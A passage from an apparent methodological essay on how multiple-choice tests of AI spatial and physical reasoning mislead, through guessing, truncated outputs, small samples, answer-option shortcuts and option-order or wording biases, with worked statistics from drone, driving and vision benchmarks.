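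When a model may decline to answer and a wrong answer loses c points, answering raises its expected score only if its chance of being right is above c/(1 + c). With the exam penalty for four options, c is 1/3 and the threshold is 25%, the same as the chance of guessing correctly. With c = 3, the threshold is 75%. The 75% threshold is closer to what a developer would want for a drone that must choose between carrying on and calling its operator. A "Not Sure" option like the one in *CausalSpatial* makes it possible to score models this way.

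### Two adjusted results

GPT-5.3 Chat has the top score on the 500 final PhysAI-Bench decisions, 52.0%. Corrected for a 25% chance of guessing right, that score becomes (0.52 − 0.25)/0.75 = 36%, and the 95% confidence interval that Ferrag and colleagues give, 47.9% to 56.4%, becomes 31% to 42%. The same correction reduces the lowest score, Ministral 3B's 25.4%, to 0.5%, which is indistinguishable from guessing.

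The 36% could mean that GPT-5.3 Chat identified the recorded action about a third of the time and had no basis for choosing in the rest. It could also mean that the model narrowed nearly every decision to two reasonable actions and then picked one. Since several of the options may be reasonable, the second reading deserves at least as much weight. The result for Claude Fable 5 slightly supports it. That model was the most expensive in the comparison but came 24th of 30 with 36.1%, behind several small and old models. This ranking is easier to explain if the test rewards agreement with one agent's habits than if it ranks models by judgment.

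The second example, from the drone question set UAVBench_MCQ, shows how the number of options can distort a comparison between topics. Ferrag and colleagues list ethics-aware and resource-constrained decisions among the persistent weaknesses of current models. The best model they tested, Qwen3 235B, got 75.5% on the ethics questions and 76.5% on multi-agent coordination. But the ethics questions have seven options, so random guessing gets only about 14% of them right. If the coordination questions have four options, correcting both scores for guessing reverses the order, giving 71.4% for ethics and 68.7% for coordination.

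The harbor question from the project's repository is a hybrid question with seven options, so ethics isn't the only style that has seven. The table gives Qwen3 235B's adjusted scores under both assumptions.

| Style | Accuracy | Adjusted, if four options | Adjusted, if seven options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics and safety | 75.5% | (has seven) | 71.4% |
| Multi-agent coordination | 76.5% | 68.7% | 72.6% |
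| Policy and compliance | 76.0% | 68.0% | 72.0% |
| Energy and resources | 71.5% | 62.0% | 66.8% |

If coordination also has seven options, the order of the subjects stays the same. Counting the options in the data would settle this. In any case, a one-point difference here is about two questions, far too few to rank the subjects. Energy is Qwen3 235B's weakest subject under either assumption.

The same problem affects the Balanced Style Score, which Ferrag and colleagues propose for finding models that do equally well in all ten styles. It multiplies a kind of average accuracy by 1 − σ/ā, where ā is the mean of the ten style accuracies and σ is their standard deviation. Suppose eight styles have four options and two have seven. A model that guesses at random then scores 25% on the eight styles and 14.3% on the two, and the imbalance lowers its score by about 19%, even though it is guessing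 in every style. Adjusting each style's accuracy for chance before combining them would avoid this.

### Scores far below chance

Two models in the UAVBench_MCQ tables scored far below random guessing. Nemotron Nano 9B V2 averaged 0.8% on the three planning styles, and Qwen3-30B-A3B averaged 5.0%. Both models had similar scores on the physical styles, which Ferrag and colleagues take as a sign that they generalize poorly to physical reasoning.

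Poor reasoning can't explain numbers like these. The published style scores come in steps of half a point, which fits 200 questions per style and the repository's "validated" set of about 2,000. Out of 200 four-option questions, a guesser can expect 50 right answers, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 6. Nemotron's 1.0% on navigation is 2 right answers. The probability that a guesser gets 2 or fewer is

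Σ C(200, i) × 0.25ⁱ × 0.75²⁰⁰⁻ⁱ for i = 0, 1, 2,

which comes to about 2 × 10⁻²². For Qwen3-30B-A3B's 9 right answers in the same style, the probability of doing that badly is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵. If the navigation questions had seven options, Nemotron's result would still be a one-in-40-billion event. A model that knew nothing about drones would have done far better than this, and a model that reliably avoided the correct option would have to be able to recognize it.

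The more likely explanation is that the evaluators never received most of the answers, because they capped every output at 16 tokens, or roughly a dozen words. According to NVIDIA's model card, Nemotron Nano 9B V2 writes out its reasoning before its final response unless the user switches the reasoning off. The cap would cut it off somewhere in its first sentence, before it had named an option. Qwen3-30B-A3B also reasons first by default, while Qwen3 VL 8B Instruct, a smaller related model that answers directly, averaged 68.8% on the same planning questions.

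This is an inference, because the results tables contain only accuracies, not counts of unreadable outputs. Phi 4 Reasoning Plus is evidence against it, since that model also reasons at length but averaged 70.2% on planning under the same cap. The companies that host these models differ in whether they count reasoning toward the cap, which may explain this result. Rerunning the two models with a higher cap would settle the question.

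Cai and colleagues found the same kind of failure with a cap a thousand times larger. Grok-4 scored 20.0% on SpatialViz, a test of mental rotation and folding, against a chance level of 25%. Its adjusted score was −6.6%, compared with scores well above zero on the other seven tests. According to a note to the table, Grok-4 scored low because some of its reasoning ran past 16,384 tokens, and the evaluators cut it off and counted those answers as wrong.

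Parse failures do more harm when they lower a good score to a mediocre one, because a score below chance is easier to notice. If unreadable outputs count as wrong, a model's score is s × a, where s is the fraction of outputs evaluators can read and a is the model's accuracy on those outputs. A model that is right 60% of the time but readable only half the time scores 30%. On four-option questions, that is 7% after adjusting for guessing, compared with 47% for the readable answers alone. Parse failures may have lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's average on the UAVBench_MCQ planning styles, which was 48.2%, compared with 67.8% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If the two models were equally accurate when readable and all of Haiku's outputs were readable, unreadable outputs on about 29% of Sonnet's questions would explain the whole gap.

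PhysAI-Bench handles this better. Ferrag and colleagues again count a parse failure as wrong, but they also report how often they could read an answer. In the tuning runs, they could read 100% of the answers from most models, 97% from GPT-5.3 Chat, and between 14% and 62% from models in the Nemotron 3 family. They conclude that these low rates largely explain the family's poor results. According to NVIDIA, a close relative of the tested Nemotron 3 model also reasons before it answers.

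In the final table, the Nemotron 3 model scored 27.9% on the 500 decisions, with a 95% interval of 25.3% to 30.6%. But the standard deviation across its three runs was 21.4 points, so the best and worst runs must have been at least 37 points apart. The interval accounts for the choice of missions but not for the variation between runs. A reader who saw only the interval would mistake a remaining failure of the test setup for a stable measurement of a weak model.

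Counting unreadable answers as wrong can be justified, because a drone can't act on an answer it doesn't receive, and excluding those answers inflates the score of a model that reaches the token limit mainly on hard questions. But if they count as wrong, the limit should suit the task. In its best tuning setting, Qwen3.7-Max took an average of 17.8 seconds and 839 tokens per PhysAI-Bench answer. A drone flying at 15 m/s covers about 267 m in that time, so a time limit would be fair for an urgent decision. A 16-token limit makes no sense for planning a mission before takeoff. Reporting the overall accuracy, the share of answers that were readable and the accuracy on those answers lets readers choose the figure that fits their use.

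### Small samples and tuned settings

A score also depends on which questions happen to be in the test. For accuracy a on n independent questions, the standard error is √(a(1 − a)/n), and the true value usually lies within about two standard errors of the score. Near 50% accuracy, that margin is 17 points either way for 35 questions, 7 points for 200 and 4 points for 500. The size of UAVBench_MCQ is therefore misleading, because a style score based on 200 of its 50,000 questions is only as precise as a score from a 200-question test.

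PhysAI-Bench shows how scores on a small set of questions can mislead. Before the final test, Ferrag and colleagues tried each model on 35 development questions in twelve settings, which combined zero, three or five solved examples with four temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is). They ran every setting three times, then used each model's best setting on 500 new questions. Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 led the development round with 70.5% each, but scored 49.1% and 46.1% on the new questions. Every model's score fell, by between 2 and 26 points, and GPT-5.3 Chat, which had tied for ninth in the development round, came first.

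Part of the drop comes from picking the best of twelve noisy results. DeepSeek V3.2 scored between 42.9% and 70.5% depending on the setting, so the choice of setting alone could have made it look mediocre or excellent. Some of the low scores may again reflect unreadable answers more than bad decisions. Kimi K2.5 scored exactly 0% in its worst setting, and random guessing would get all 35 questions wrong only about once in 24,000 tries. Solved examples show a model how to format its answer as well as how to decide.

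But selection can't fully explain the drop. Even Grok 4.5's worst setting on the development questions scored 56.2%, higher than its final score, and GPT-5.3 Chat's worst setting also beat its final score. The 35 development questions were probably easier for strong models than the 500. Because all the models answered the same 35, one lucky draw of questions would raise many scores at once, so the drop across every model is weaker evidence of overtuning than it seems.

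Repeating the runs does not protect against an unrepresentative set of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 68.6% on the development questions in all three runs, with a standard deviation of zero, and then 44.8% on the new ones. The repeats showed only that it performs consistently on those 35 questions. For unclear reasons, several development scores would fit three runs of 33 questions instead of 35. For example, 67.68% equals 67 right answers out of 99. In that case, each question is worth 3 points.

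Ferrag and colleagues locked the settings before the final test and drew its 500 questions from different missions, which makes the final scores much more trustworthy than the development scores. They also resampled whole missions when computing the intervals, because decisions from one mission tend to resemble each other. The intervals of the top three models overlap heavily (GPT-5.2 Chat's runs from 45.4% to 53.5%), so their order is uncertain. All the models answered the same questions, so counting the decisions that one model got right and another got wrong would separate them better.

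## Tests with the image or the question removed

A blind test is a simple way to check whether a model needs the image or video. The evaluator gives the model only the question and the options, then compares its score with chance and with its score when the image or video is included. A choices-only test gives the model only the options. If the score stays well above chance, the model can find some of the answers without the evidence that the questions are about.

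Without visual input, GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU, a set of college-level questions with figures, but only 34.0% of those in VSI-Bench, the set about videos of indoor spaces. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), who ran both tests in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, warn against concluding that VSI-Bench is less vulnerable to shortcuts. A blind test measures how well a model already answers without visual input, but not how well it could do so after learning the patterns in the benchmark.

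### Knowing about refrigerators and knowing about the test

Brown and colleagues define a knowledge-based shortcut as using general knowledge, such as the usual height of a refrigerator, in place of the video. A statistical shortcut relies on patterns in the answers of a particular benchmark. For example, more than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer "2". Some questions in CV-Bench, which uses single images, ask which of two objects is closer to the camera. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that include them, while bookcases are closer in none of their 42.

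Whether general knowledge counts as cheating depends on what the score is for. A household robot should know how tall refrigerators are and use this when its view is poor. But a developer who wants to know what a model can get out of a video learns nothing from a question the model can answer from memory. Relying on patterns in the benchmark's answers, such as counts that are often two, is worse because those patterns are useless elsewhere.

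Comparing language models of different sizes can help indicate which kind of shortcut they use, since bigger models have learned more facts. Brown and colleagues compared three sizes of LLaVA-OneVision, a model that takes images and video. On MMMU, the blind score rose with model size, and the increase was larger than the gain from adding the images. On VSI-Bench, the blind score stayed flat.

Some questions can be answered from either general knowledge or patterns in the benchmark. The dishwashers in VSI-Bench average 90.4 cm in their longest dimension, with a standard deviation of only 3.4 cm. A model could have learned this size from product descriptions or from other questions in the set. Radiators average 146 cm with a standard deviation of 110 cm, so neither source helps much and the model needs the visual input.

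### Training on part of the test

Brown and colleagues train a model on the test itself to find patterns that it has not yet had a chance to learn. They split the questions at random into five parts. They then fine-tune Qwen2-7B, a small text-only language model, on the questions, options and correct answers in four parts, and score it on the fifth. They repeat this until each part has been held out once, so every question is answered by a model that did not train on it. Finally, they subtract the same model's score before any training. The difference estimates how much a model can improve its score by learning patterns in the test's text.

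The table shows the scores before and after training. The model never receives an image or video.

| Set | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench, multiple choice | 25.5 | 39.1 |
| VSI-Bench, numerical | 24.0 | 46.0 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| MMMU, multiple choice | 34.2 | 33.6 |

The multiple-choice figures are the average probability, in percent, that the model assigns to the correct answer, rather than its accuracy. A model that gave the correct answer 40% and each of three wrong answers 20% on every question would score 40 in this table, but its accuracy would be 100%. The figures are useful for comparing a model before and after training, but not for comparing it with GPT-4o's 34.0%.

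MMStar is the control. Its developers removed questions that language models had answered correctly without the image, then chose the final set by hand. Before training, Qwen2-7B's blind scores on MMStar and the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench are about the same, so a blind test alone doesn't distinguish the two sets. Training raises its score by 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench. It barely improves the model's score on MMMU, which suggests that GPT-4o's high blind score there comes from prior knowledge.

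Part of this contrast may come from the sizes of the question sets. Brown and colleagues used 847 multiple-choice questions from MMMU and all 5,130 questions from VSI-Bench, so the model had far fewer MMMU examples to learn from. They say that a small gain is only a lower bound and that a stronger model might gain more.

A large gain can also have causes other than shortcuts. Several questions in VSI-Bench concern the same room, so a random split lets the model learn about a room from one question and use it on another. When Brown and colleagues kept all the questions about a room together, the gain over the whole set fell only from 17.9 to 17.0 points. Training may also teach the model the expected answer format. On CV-Bench, the untrained model often began its reply with a word instead of an option letter. Brown and colleagues gave those replies the score of a random guess. Counting them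 as wrong would have raised the gain from 13.1 to 18.4 points for a reason unrelated to shortcuts.

Another audit takes less compute and is easier for people to inspect. It uses a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, with hand-picked features of the text, such as the average size of a kind of object in the other questions. On the object-size questions, the forest scored 61.4% of the available credit, compared with 29.9% for a baseline based on the most frequent answers. Nearly all of its predictive power came from the average size of the object's category. Developers can address this by removing questions about objects with predictable sizes, such as dishwashers, or by finding examples of unusual size.

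### What a model learns from similar questions

Many developers train on questions generated from the same templates as the test questions, and the two sets share the same patterns. Brown and colleagues generated 10,000 new questions with VSI-Bench's templates, using rooms that are not in the test, and fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B on them. Its score rose by 20.4 points with video, from 36.7 to 57.1, and by 18.8 points without video, from 25.9 to 44.7.

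The advantage of having the video over answering blind grew by just 1.6 points, from 10.8 to 12.4. A large improvement in spatial understanding is therefore unlikely, even though anyone who saw only the sighted scores would report one.

However, shortcuts may not account for 18.8 of the 20.4 points, because the model may use the video to answer a question even when it could answer it blind. A higher blind score also leaves less room for the video to help. Before fine-tuning, the blind model missed 74.1% of the available credit, and adding the video recovered 10.8 points, or about 15% of what was missing. Afterwards it missed 55.3%, and the video recovered 12.4 points, or about 22%. This calculation is the chance adjustment with the blind score in place of chance, and it suggests that the model got somewhat better at using video. The evidence is weak either way, but it is a reason to publish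 both scores so that readers can calculate the difference.

### Repairing the set

Brown and colleagues then wrote filters for each type of question in VSI-Bench. One filter removes a question about an object's size if the size is close to the average for that kind of object. The filters removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions, or 54%. The remaining 2,362 make up VSI-Bench-Debiased.

On this smaller set, the fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B scores 32.0 without the video (down from 44.7) and 48.7 with it (down from 57.1), so the advantage from video grows from 12.4 to 16.7 points. To check whether this increase came simply from having fewer questions, Brown and colleagues also removed 54% of the questions at random, ten times. The advantage then averaged 12.4 points, which suggests that the increase depends on which questions are removed. For Cambrian-S, a model specialized in spatial reasoning, the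 advantage grew from 19.2 to 26.0 points with the filters but was 19.4 with random removal.

The advantage grew much less for models that started with lower blind scores, and for LLaVA-OneVision-7B it fell slightly, from 9.0 to 8.5 points. This makes sense if those models had never learned the patterns that the filters remove.

The filters used to make the repaired set removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones. This raised the share of easy questions in that category from 22% to 55%, even though the repaired set is supposed to be harder. For this reason, Brown and colleagues offer it as a separate test rather than a replacement. They did not repeat the audit on the questions that were left, so some shortcuts surely remain.

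An automatic version, which ranks questions by how well the random forest predicts them, did less well than the hand-written filters. With the same share of questions removed, it brought the advantage to between 14.1 and 14.7 points. The questions removed also depend heavily on the model used for the audit, so another developer with another model would produce a different "debiased" set. In one comparison, the forest and the language model flagged 1,132 different questions between them and agreed on only 68.

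Other researchers already use the debiased set to support claims about their own models. In *Ouroboros-Spatial*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained two models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on spatial questions that the original models had generated and screened. The rejected questions included those that could be answered from language alone, such as how many bathtubs are in a room. The trained models scored 62.7 and 63.3 on VSI-Bench and 6.3 points lower on the debiased version. Zhao and colleagues take the small drop as confirmation that their models understand space and have not just memorized typical answers.

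A drop of 6.3 points is weak evidence, because it lies between the drops LLaVA-Video-7B showed before and after it learned the patterns. With video, that model lost 5.4 points on the debiased set before fine-tuning and 8.4 points after. The comparison is rough, because Zhao and colleagues average over question types and Brown and colleagues over questions. A blind run of the two new models on both versions would be much more informative than the drop alone.

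### Options without the question

Unlike the audits described so far, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) removed the question in *Artifacts or Abduction*. They showed four language models a few solved examples, then gave them only the answer options from three text-only tests of school science, general knowledge and everyday situations. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, the model did significantly better than always giving the most frequent answer. The best result was 58.5%, by LLaMA-2 on HellaSwag, a four-option test of choosing how a description of an everyday scene continues.

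HellaSwag was also the only one of the three tests in which people wrote the correct answers and a language model wrote the distractors. Balepur and colleagues suspect that the correct answers and distractors differ in style, and they advise developers to produce all the options the same way. They found no strong evidence that the models had memorized the tests. On the other two tests, models were less accurate when they judged each option separately than when they saw all four. Some of their success therefore came from comparing the options, for instance by spotting the odd one out.

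Prompting a model in this way finds only the cues that it already responds to. Chandak and colleagues instead trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct answer from the options alone. They used a benchmark's own training questions if it had any, and otherwise trained on half of the test and scored the model on the other half. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test drawn from human exams, the trained model got 39%, where chance is 25%. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version in which GPT-4 Turbo wrote extra wrong options, raising the number of options from four to ten, it got 41%, where chance is 10%. Adjusted for chance, the scores are 19% on MMLU and 34% on MMLU-Pro.

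The two raw scores are suspiciously close. A classifier that recognized all six added distractors would have four options left, and it would probably score about as well on those as on MMLU. This is only a guess at the cause, because the sets also differ in other ways. If it is right, the six extra options made the test barely harder for a model that had learned how GPT-4 Turbo writes wrong answers.

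Other sets that relied on language models gave similar results. When a language model wrote an imitation of MMLU from scratch, including the questions and options, the trained classifier scored 61%. On SuperGPQA, which its developers made by expanding a graduate-level science test with the help of language models, the classifier scored 34%, where chance is 10%. The most important result for vision models is on MMMU-Pro, a ten-option version of MMMU, where the classifier chose the correct answer 51% of the time with neither the image nor the question.

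Chandak and colleagues also show that such a set is hard to repair. Other researchers had selected a cleaner subset of HellaSwag, called GoldenSwag, on which models do worse when given only the options. But the trained classifier got 93% on GoldenSwag, compared with 87% on HellaSwag, so the selection had left patterns that a model could learn even more easily.

### Two sets that stand up better

*CausalSpatial*, the test about collisions, blocked views and the paths of objects, reports results for four reduced versions of its questions. The four models in this check scored between 44.7% and 52.2% on the full questions, between 9.5% and 18.2% with the question but no image, and between 1.5% and 14.0% with only the options. The paper concludes that there is no evidence of shortcuts.

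These scores are so low because the models could answer "Not Sure", which counts as wrong. Given only the options, they did so between 65.0% and 90.9% of the time. If "Yes" and "No" are equally common, a model that always answered "Yes" would get about 32% of the whole test right, which is more than these models scored. Answering "Not Sure" is sensible here, but it makes the check weak, because the options may still contain cues that the models did not use.

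The replies other than "Not Sure" are better evidence. Without the image, Qwen3-VL-4B declined 54.0% of the questions and got 12.8% right, which is 28% of the ones it answered. The other three models were right on between 24% and 27% of the questions they answered. Random guessing gets 28.6%, according to the paper, so the text seems to help little without the image. With only the options, the results varied widely. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B was right on 40% of the questions it answered and Qwen3-VL-4B on 5%. Given what happened with GoldenSwag, the natural next step would be to try a trained classifier, particularly since templates generate the questions.

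MindCube is a set about objects that are out of view. A typical question shows several photographs taken around an object and asks what is behind the viewer in one of them. Its developers, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial Mental Modeling from Limited Views*, replaced the photographs with written descriptions, either brief or detailed. The detailed ones concentrated on where objects are in relation to each other. Accuracy fell for all three models they tried:

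| Model | Photographs | Detailed descriptions | Brief descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 47.1% | 35.9% | 34.2% |
| RoboBrain-8B | 41.8% | 35.6% | 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.3% | 28.8% | 27.0% |

Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that their questions depend on vision. That is a fair reading for LLaVA-OneVision and RoboBrain, which lost most of their lead over chance (32.4% on the full set) when descriptions replaced the photographs. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was at chance even with the photographs, so its drop is little evidence that the questions depend on vision.

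The experiment measures something different from a blind test, though. A description contains some of the evidence, and whoever writes it has to decide what to mention before knowing the question. Two photographs may show the same plant from different sides, but if the descriptions call it "a plant" and "some greenery", they no longer show that it is the same plant. The loss may therefore come from poor descriptions as much as from anything that only an image can convey.

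### Whether models take the shortcut

An audit can show that a model could have found an answer without the evidence, but it doesn't show whether any given model did.

Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested whether models rely on the options alone. They used pairs of questions with the same two options, such as "the sun" and "the rain", where the correct answer to one question is the wrong answer to the other. A model that considers only the options will choose the same answer twice and get one of the two right, which is no better than guessing. Balepur and Rudinger found 820 such questions by searching six existing sets of commonsense questions, including PIQA, for correct answers that were wrong answers to other questions. Because they reused existing questions, they didn't introduce new writing habits.

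Twelve models answered the full questions. A model whose rank depended on cues in the options should have dropped in the ranking on the paired set, but none dropped far. Kendall's τ between the two rankings was 0.88 or 0.91, depending on the number of solved examples in the prompt, which means that only three or four of the 66 pairs of models changed order.

This is good evidence that the rankings did not just measure skill at guessing from the options. It is weaker evidence that the scores are accurate, because if all 12 models relied on the options to a similar degree, their scores would all be too high and the ranking would look the same. The study also covers only text questions and models from 2024 or earlier. The same method would suit VSI-Bench well, since its relative-direction questions reuse a small set of answers such as "front-left".

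A second reply is that doing well without the question can take real ability. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 newer models only the options from three text tests and told them to use any strategy necessary. All of them beat chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% on school science. Letting the models reason before answering improved their choices-only score in only 15 of 36 cases. The researchers read 180 of the reasoning traces. Sometimes the models relied on superficial cues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, they recalled relevant facts, ruled out options that were false in themselves, or tried to work out what the question was. When a model tried to infer the question, its guess matched the real question's meaning 83% of the time if it then chose the correct answer, and 9% of the time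 if it chose a wrong one.

The braking-drone question shows how the options alone can reveal the answer. They are 3 m, 22.5 m, 45 m and 75 m. A reader who suspects that the question is about stopping distance and that the distractors come from common mistakes might try 3 as the speed divided by the deceleration and 75 as the speed multiplied by it. Multiplying the two gives the speed squared, 225, so the speed is 15 m/s and the deceleration is 5 m/s². The stopping distance is then 225/10 = 22.5 m. This takes more physics than the original question and works only because the distractors are good. But 22.5 is also the only option with a decimal point, so a model biased toward such numbers would choose it without any of this reasoning and get the same credit in a choices-only test.

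Balepur and colleagues suggest reading a model's reasoning to tell whether a correct answer is impressive or the question is faulty. In one case, a model had to choose between a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. It correctly picked the engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, this strategy no longer worked. However, a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer. The reasoning in this study passed three standard checks (for example, planted clues showed up in it), and Balepur and colleagues treat it as soft evidence.

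They also found that three models scored about the same on SuperGPQA with and without the question when the models answered without reasoning first, which supports the critics. Those models' full scores may have come entirely from the options. When the models reasoned first, the two scores clearly differed, so the same test can be a poor measure of a model that answers directly and a better measure of one that reasons first.

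The second reply only partly holds for physical reasoning. Working out the missing question takes real skill with language and tests, but it doesn't show that a model can see that the lamp is to the left of the stove. A developer who wants to know how well a model sees should discount answers the model can infer this way.

Passing an audit doesn't prove that a question is sound. Brown and colleagues point out that removing the image can't reveal a shortcut that depends on the image. Suppose a question asks which of two objects is closer, and the larger one usually is. A model that picks the larger object will fail when the image is removed and do well when it is present, without judging depth. To catch this shortcut, a developer has to change the scene.

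### Auditing the drone and driving sets

UAVBench_MCQ, AgentDrive-MCQ and PhysAI-Bench contain no images, so a choices-only classifier like the one Chandak and colleagues trained would be a suitable audit. Brown and colleagues needed about 36 minutes on one graphics processor to audit the 5,130 questions in VSI-Bench. At that rate, all 50,000 questions in UAVBench_MCQ would take around six hours.

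A classifier that sees only the answer options may well find a pattern in UAVBench_MCQ, because a language model wrote the keys and the distractors together. In the harbor question, option G is the only one that combines three actions (slow down, descend and steer around the obstacles). A classifier that had learned to pick the most complete plan would choose G without reading the stem. This is only one question, but training a classifier on a few thousand could show whether the pattern is common.

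The five questions about each driving scenario in AgentDrive-MCQ may share numbers and phrases in their options, so an auditor should keep them together when splitting the set, as Brown and colleagues did with rooms. The auditor should also score the physics questions separately, because a model can reconstruct the problem from good numerical distractors, as in the braking example.

In PhysAI-Bench, the model that proposed the distractors never saw the key, so it could not make the key stand out. But the key is an agent's recorded action, so it has a different origin from the distractors, as in HellaSwag. If the wording is uniform, little of that difference may show, but the kind of action could still give the key away, since most keys are navigation or planning. The 10,178 decisions are enough to train a classifier that sees only the options, provided that no mission is divided between the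 training and test sets. If that classifier scored 45%, GPT-5.3 Chat's 52.0% would be poor evidence that it had understood the missions.

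## Tests that change the answer options but not the question

A choices-only test can reveal that the options contain clues to the answer, but it also changes the task. A less drastic test keeps the question, image and correct answer but reorders, rewords, adds or removes options. If a model can identify that a lamp is to the left of a stove, these changes should have little effect on whether it answers correctly.

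### The order of the options

Language models often favor one letter or position, especially when they are unsure. The effect on the score depends on where the correct answers are. If a developer spreads them evenly over four letters, a model that always picks C scores 25%, the same as random guessing. But if the developer lists numbers in ascending order and tends to put a distractor on either side of the correct value, the middle positions hold more than their share of correct answers. The braking-drone question lists its options in ascending order, with 22.5 m in second place.

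Text unrelated to the question can change which answer letter a model prefers. In *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, Zhang (2026) gave eight open vision-language models two-option questions about depth and position, and inserted neutral filler text just before the answer letter. This lowered scores by up to 9.3 points, which Zhang attributes to a shift in the letters the models preferred. When the filler ended the model's turn and the answer came in a new one, every model stayed within 2.3 points of its usual score. So changing the prompt template alone can move a score by several points.

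Circular evaluation is the usual remedy. The evaluator asks a question with k options k times, moving every option along one place each time. Cai and colleagues describe soft scoring, which treats each rotation as a separate question, and hard scoring, which gives credit only if the model gets every rotation right. In the braking question, the correct answer, 22.5 m, would be option B, then C, then D, then A. A model that always answers B gets one of the four rotations right, so it scores 25% under soft scoring and 0% under hard scoring. Random guessing gets all four rotations right with probability (1/4)⁴ = 1/256, or 0.4%.

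Cai and colleagues tried both methods on three sizes of GPT-5. The table gives the results for MMSI, a set of four-option spatial questions that involve more than one image. The last column is the ordinary score adjusted for chance.

| Model | Ordinary | Soft circular | Hard circular | Ordinary, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 41.9% | 41.4% | 26.1% | 22.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 33.1% | 32.2% | 13.8% | 10.8% |
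| GPT-5-nano | 31.3% | 29.2% | 9.8% | 8.4% |

GPT-5-nano loses more than two thirds of its score under hard scoring. Most of that drop comes from removing credit for lucky guesses, since the hard scores are close to the chance-adjusted ones. The soft scores barely differ from the ordinary ones, so the original order of the options did little to raise these models' scores.

The last two columns match, but they could have differed. A model that always narrows a question down to the correct answer and one other option, then picks between them at random, would have an adjusted score of 33% but pass all four rotations only (1/2)⁴ = 6% of the time. The match suggests that on MMSI the models either settled on an answer or guessed among all the options, and seldom guessed between two.

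A model can choose the correct answer in every rotation without knowing that it is correct, though, because rotation exposes a preference for a position but not for a kind of content. A model that prefers numbers with decimal points would choose 22.5 m every time and get full credit.

The results on SITE, a broader set of spatial questions, are harder to interpret. GPT-5-nano fell from 71.0% to 61.5% under soft scoring and to 48.0% under hard scoring, while GPT-5 fell only from 80.1% to 78.3% and 72.4%. Luck can't explain the drop under soft scoring, because a guesser does equally well in any order. The original order may have suited GPT-5-nano. The drop may also come from weighting, because soft scoring counts a six-option question six times and a two-option question twice. Cai and colleagues give this weighting as the reason soft scores are sometimes higher than ordinary ones, but it could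 also make them lower.

The three models stayed in the same order under every scoring method, so Cai and colleagues used ordinary scoring for nearly all their other results, which saves a lot of computing. That is reasonable for ranking models. But three sizes of one model are about the easiest set to keep in order, and a stable ranking doesn't show how accurate each model is. GPT-5's MMSI score is 42% or 26% depending on the method, and that difference matters to someone deciding whether to rely on the model.

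### A third option that ruins a correct answer

The wording of the options can affect a model's answer more than their order does. *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests nine open models on simple rendered scenes containing a sphere and either a cube or a dog. Each question is whether one object is to the left of, to the right of, in front of or behind the other. In the paper's opening example, a model chooses correctly between "left" and "right" in both orders, but when "behind" is added as a third option, the model picks it in all six orders.

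The test gave credit only when a model was right in every possible order of the options. There are 2 orders for two options, 6 for three and 24 for four, so this is stricter than rotation and gets stricter as the list grows. A model that is right 95% of the time in each order, independently, would pass 90% of two-option questions, 74% of three-option ones and 29% of four-option ones. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 37.2% with two options, 8.3% with three and 0.9% with four, but this drop is therefore weak evidence that extra options confuse it.

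The better evidence comes from 55 selected cases. Each case combines one model, one set of images, one true direction, one wrong direction and one added direction. To qualify, the model had to get every two-option question right and lose at least 80 points when the third direction was added. If Ma and colleagues tried every combination, there were 9 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 648 candidates, so about one in twelve qualified. The average loss in these cases was 97.8 points, but that figure is high largely because the selection excluded losses under 80.

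The controls are more convincing because nobody selected their cases by outcome. When the third option was an irrelevant word ("quartz", "violin" or "lantern"), accuracy fell by an average of 16.7 points. When the third option was a direction, models that answered wrongly chose it 97.7% of the time, but when it was an irrelevant word, they chose it only 1.3% of the time. In another control, Ma and colleagues kept two options and replaced the original wrong one with the direction that had caused errors. Accuracy fell from 100% to 16.3%.

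That last result means the third option is not really needed. A model that can tell left from right, but prefers "behind" to "left" whatever the picture, will get a perfect score on a test that never offers "behind", and that score is accurate only for the two options offered.

Ma and colleagues tested whether the models could distinguish "left" from "behind" in the image by using a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal state. On questions that the models got wrong, the probe recovered the true direction 99.8% of the time, but only 13.7% of the time when a blank image replaced the scene. The information from the image had evidently reached the models' internal state, but the models did not use it to answer.

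The fix supports the same conclusion. Ma and colleagues trained only the language part of each model, using images of a single pair of objects. In the 55 cases, accuracy rose from 2.2% to 91.7% with three options and from 3.8% to 81.6% with all four. Such narrow training is very unlikely to have taught the models to see. Changing the prompt's instructions raised accuracy to only 10.7% at best.

It is unclear how common the problem is in stronger models, because all nine models tested have 8 billion parameters or fewer. One of them, Qwen2-VL-7B, gained only 3.1 points from the training on four-option questions across six datasets, which suggests it had little of the problem to begin with. Even if the problem is rare, a robot planner's score on a test with the options "turn left" and "turn right" may no longer apply once a developer adds "reverse" to its commands.

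### The same photographs with and without options

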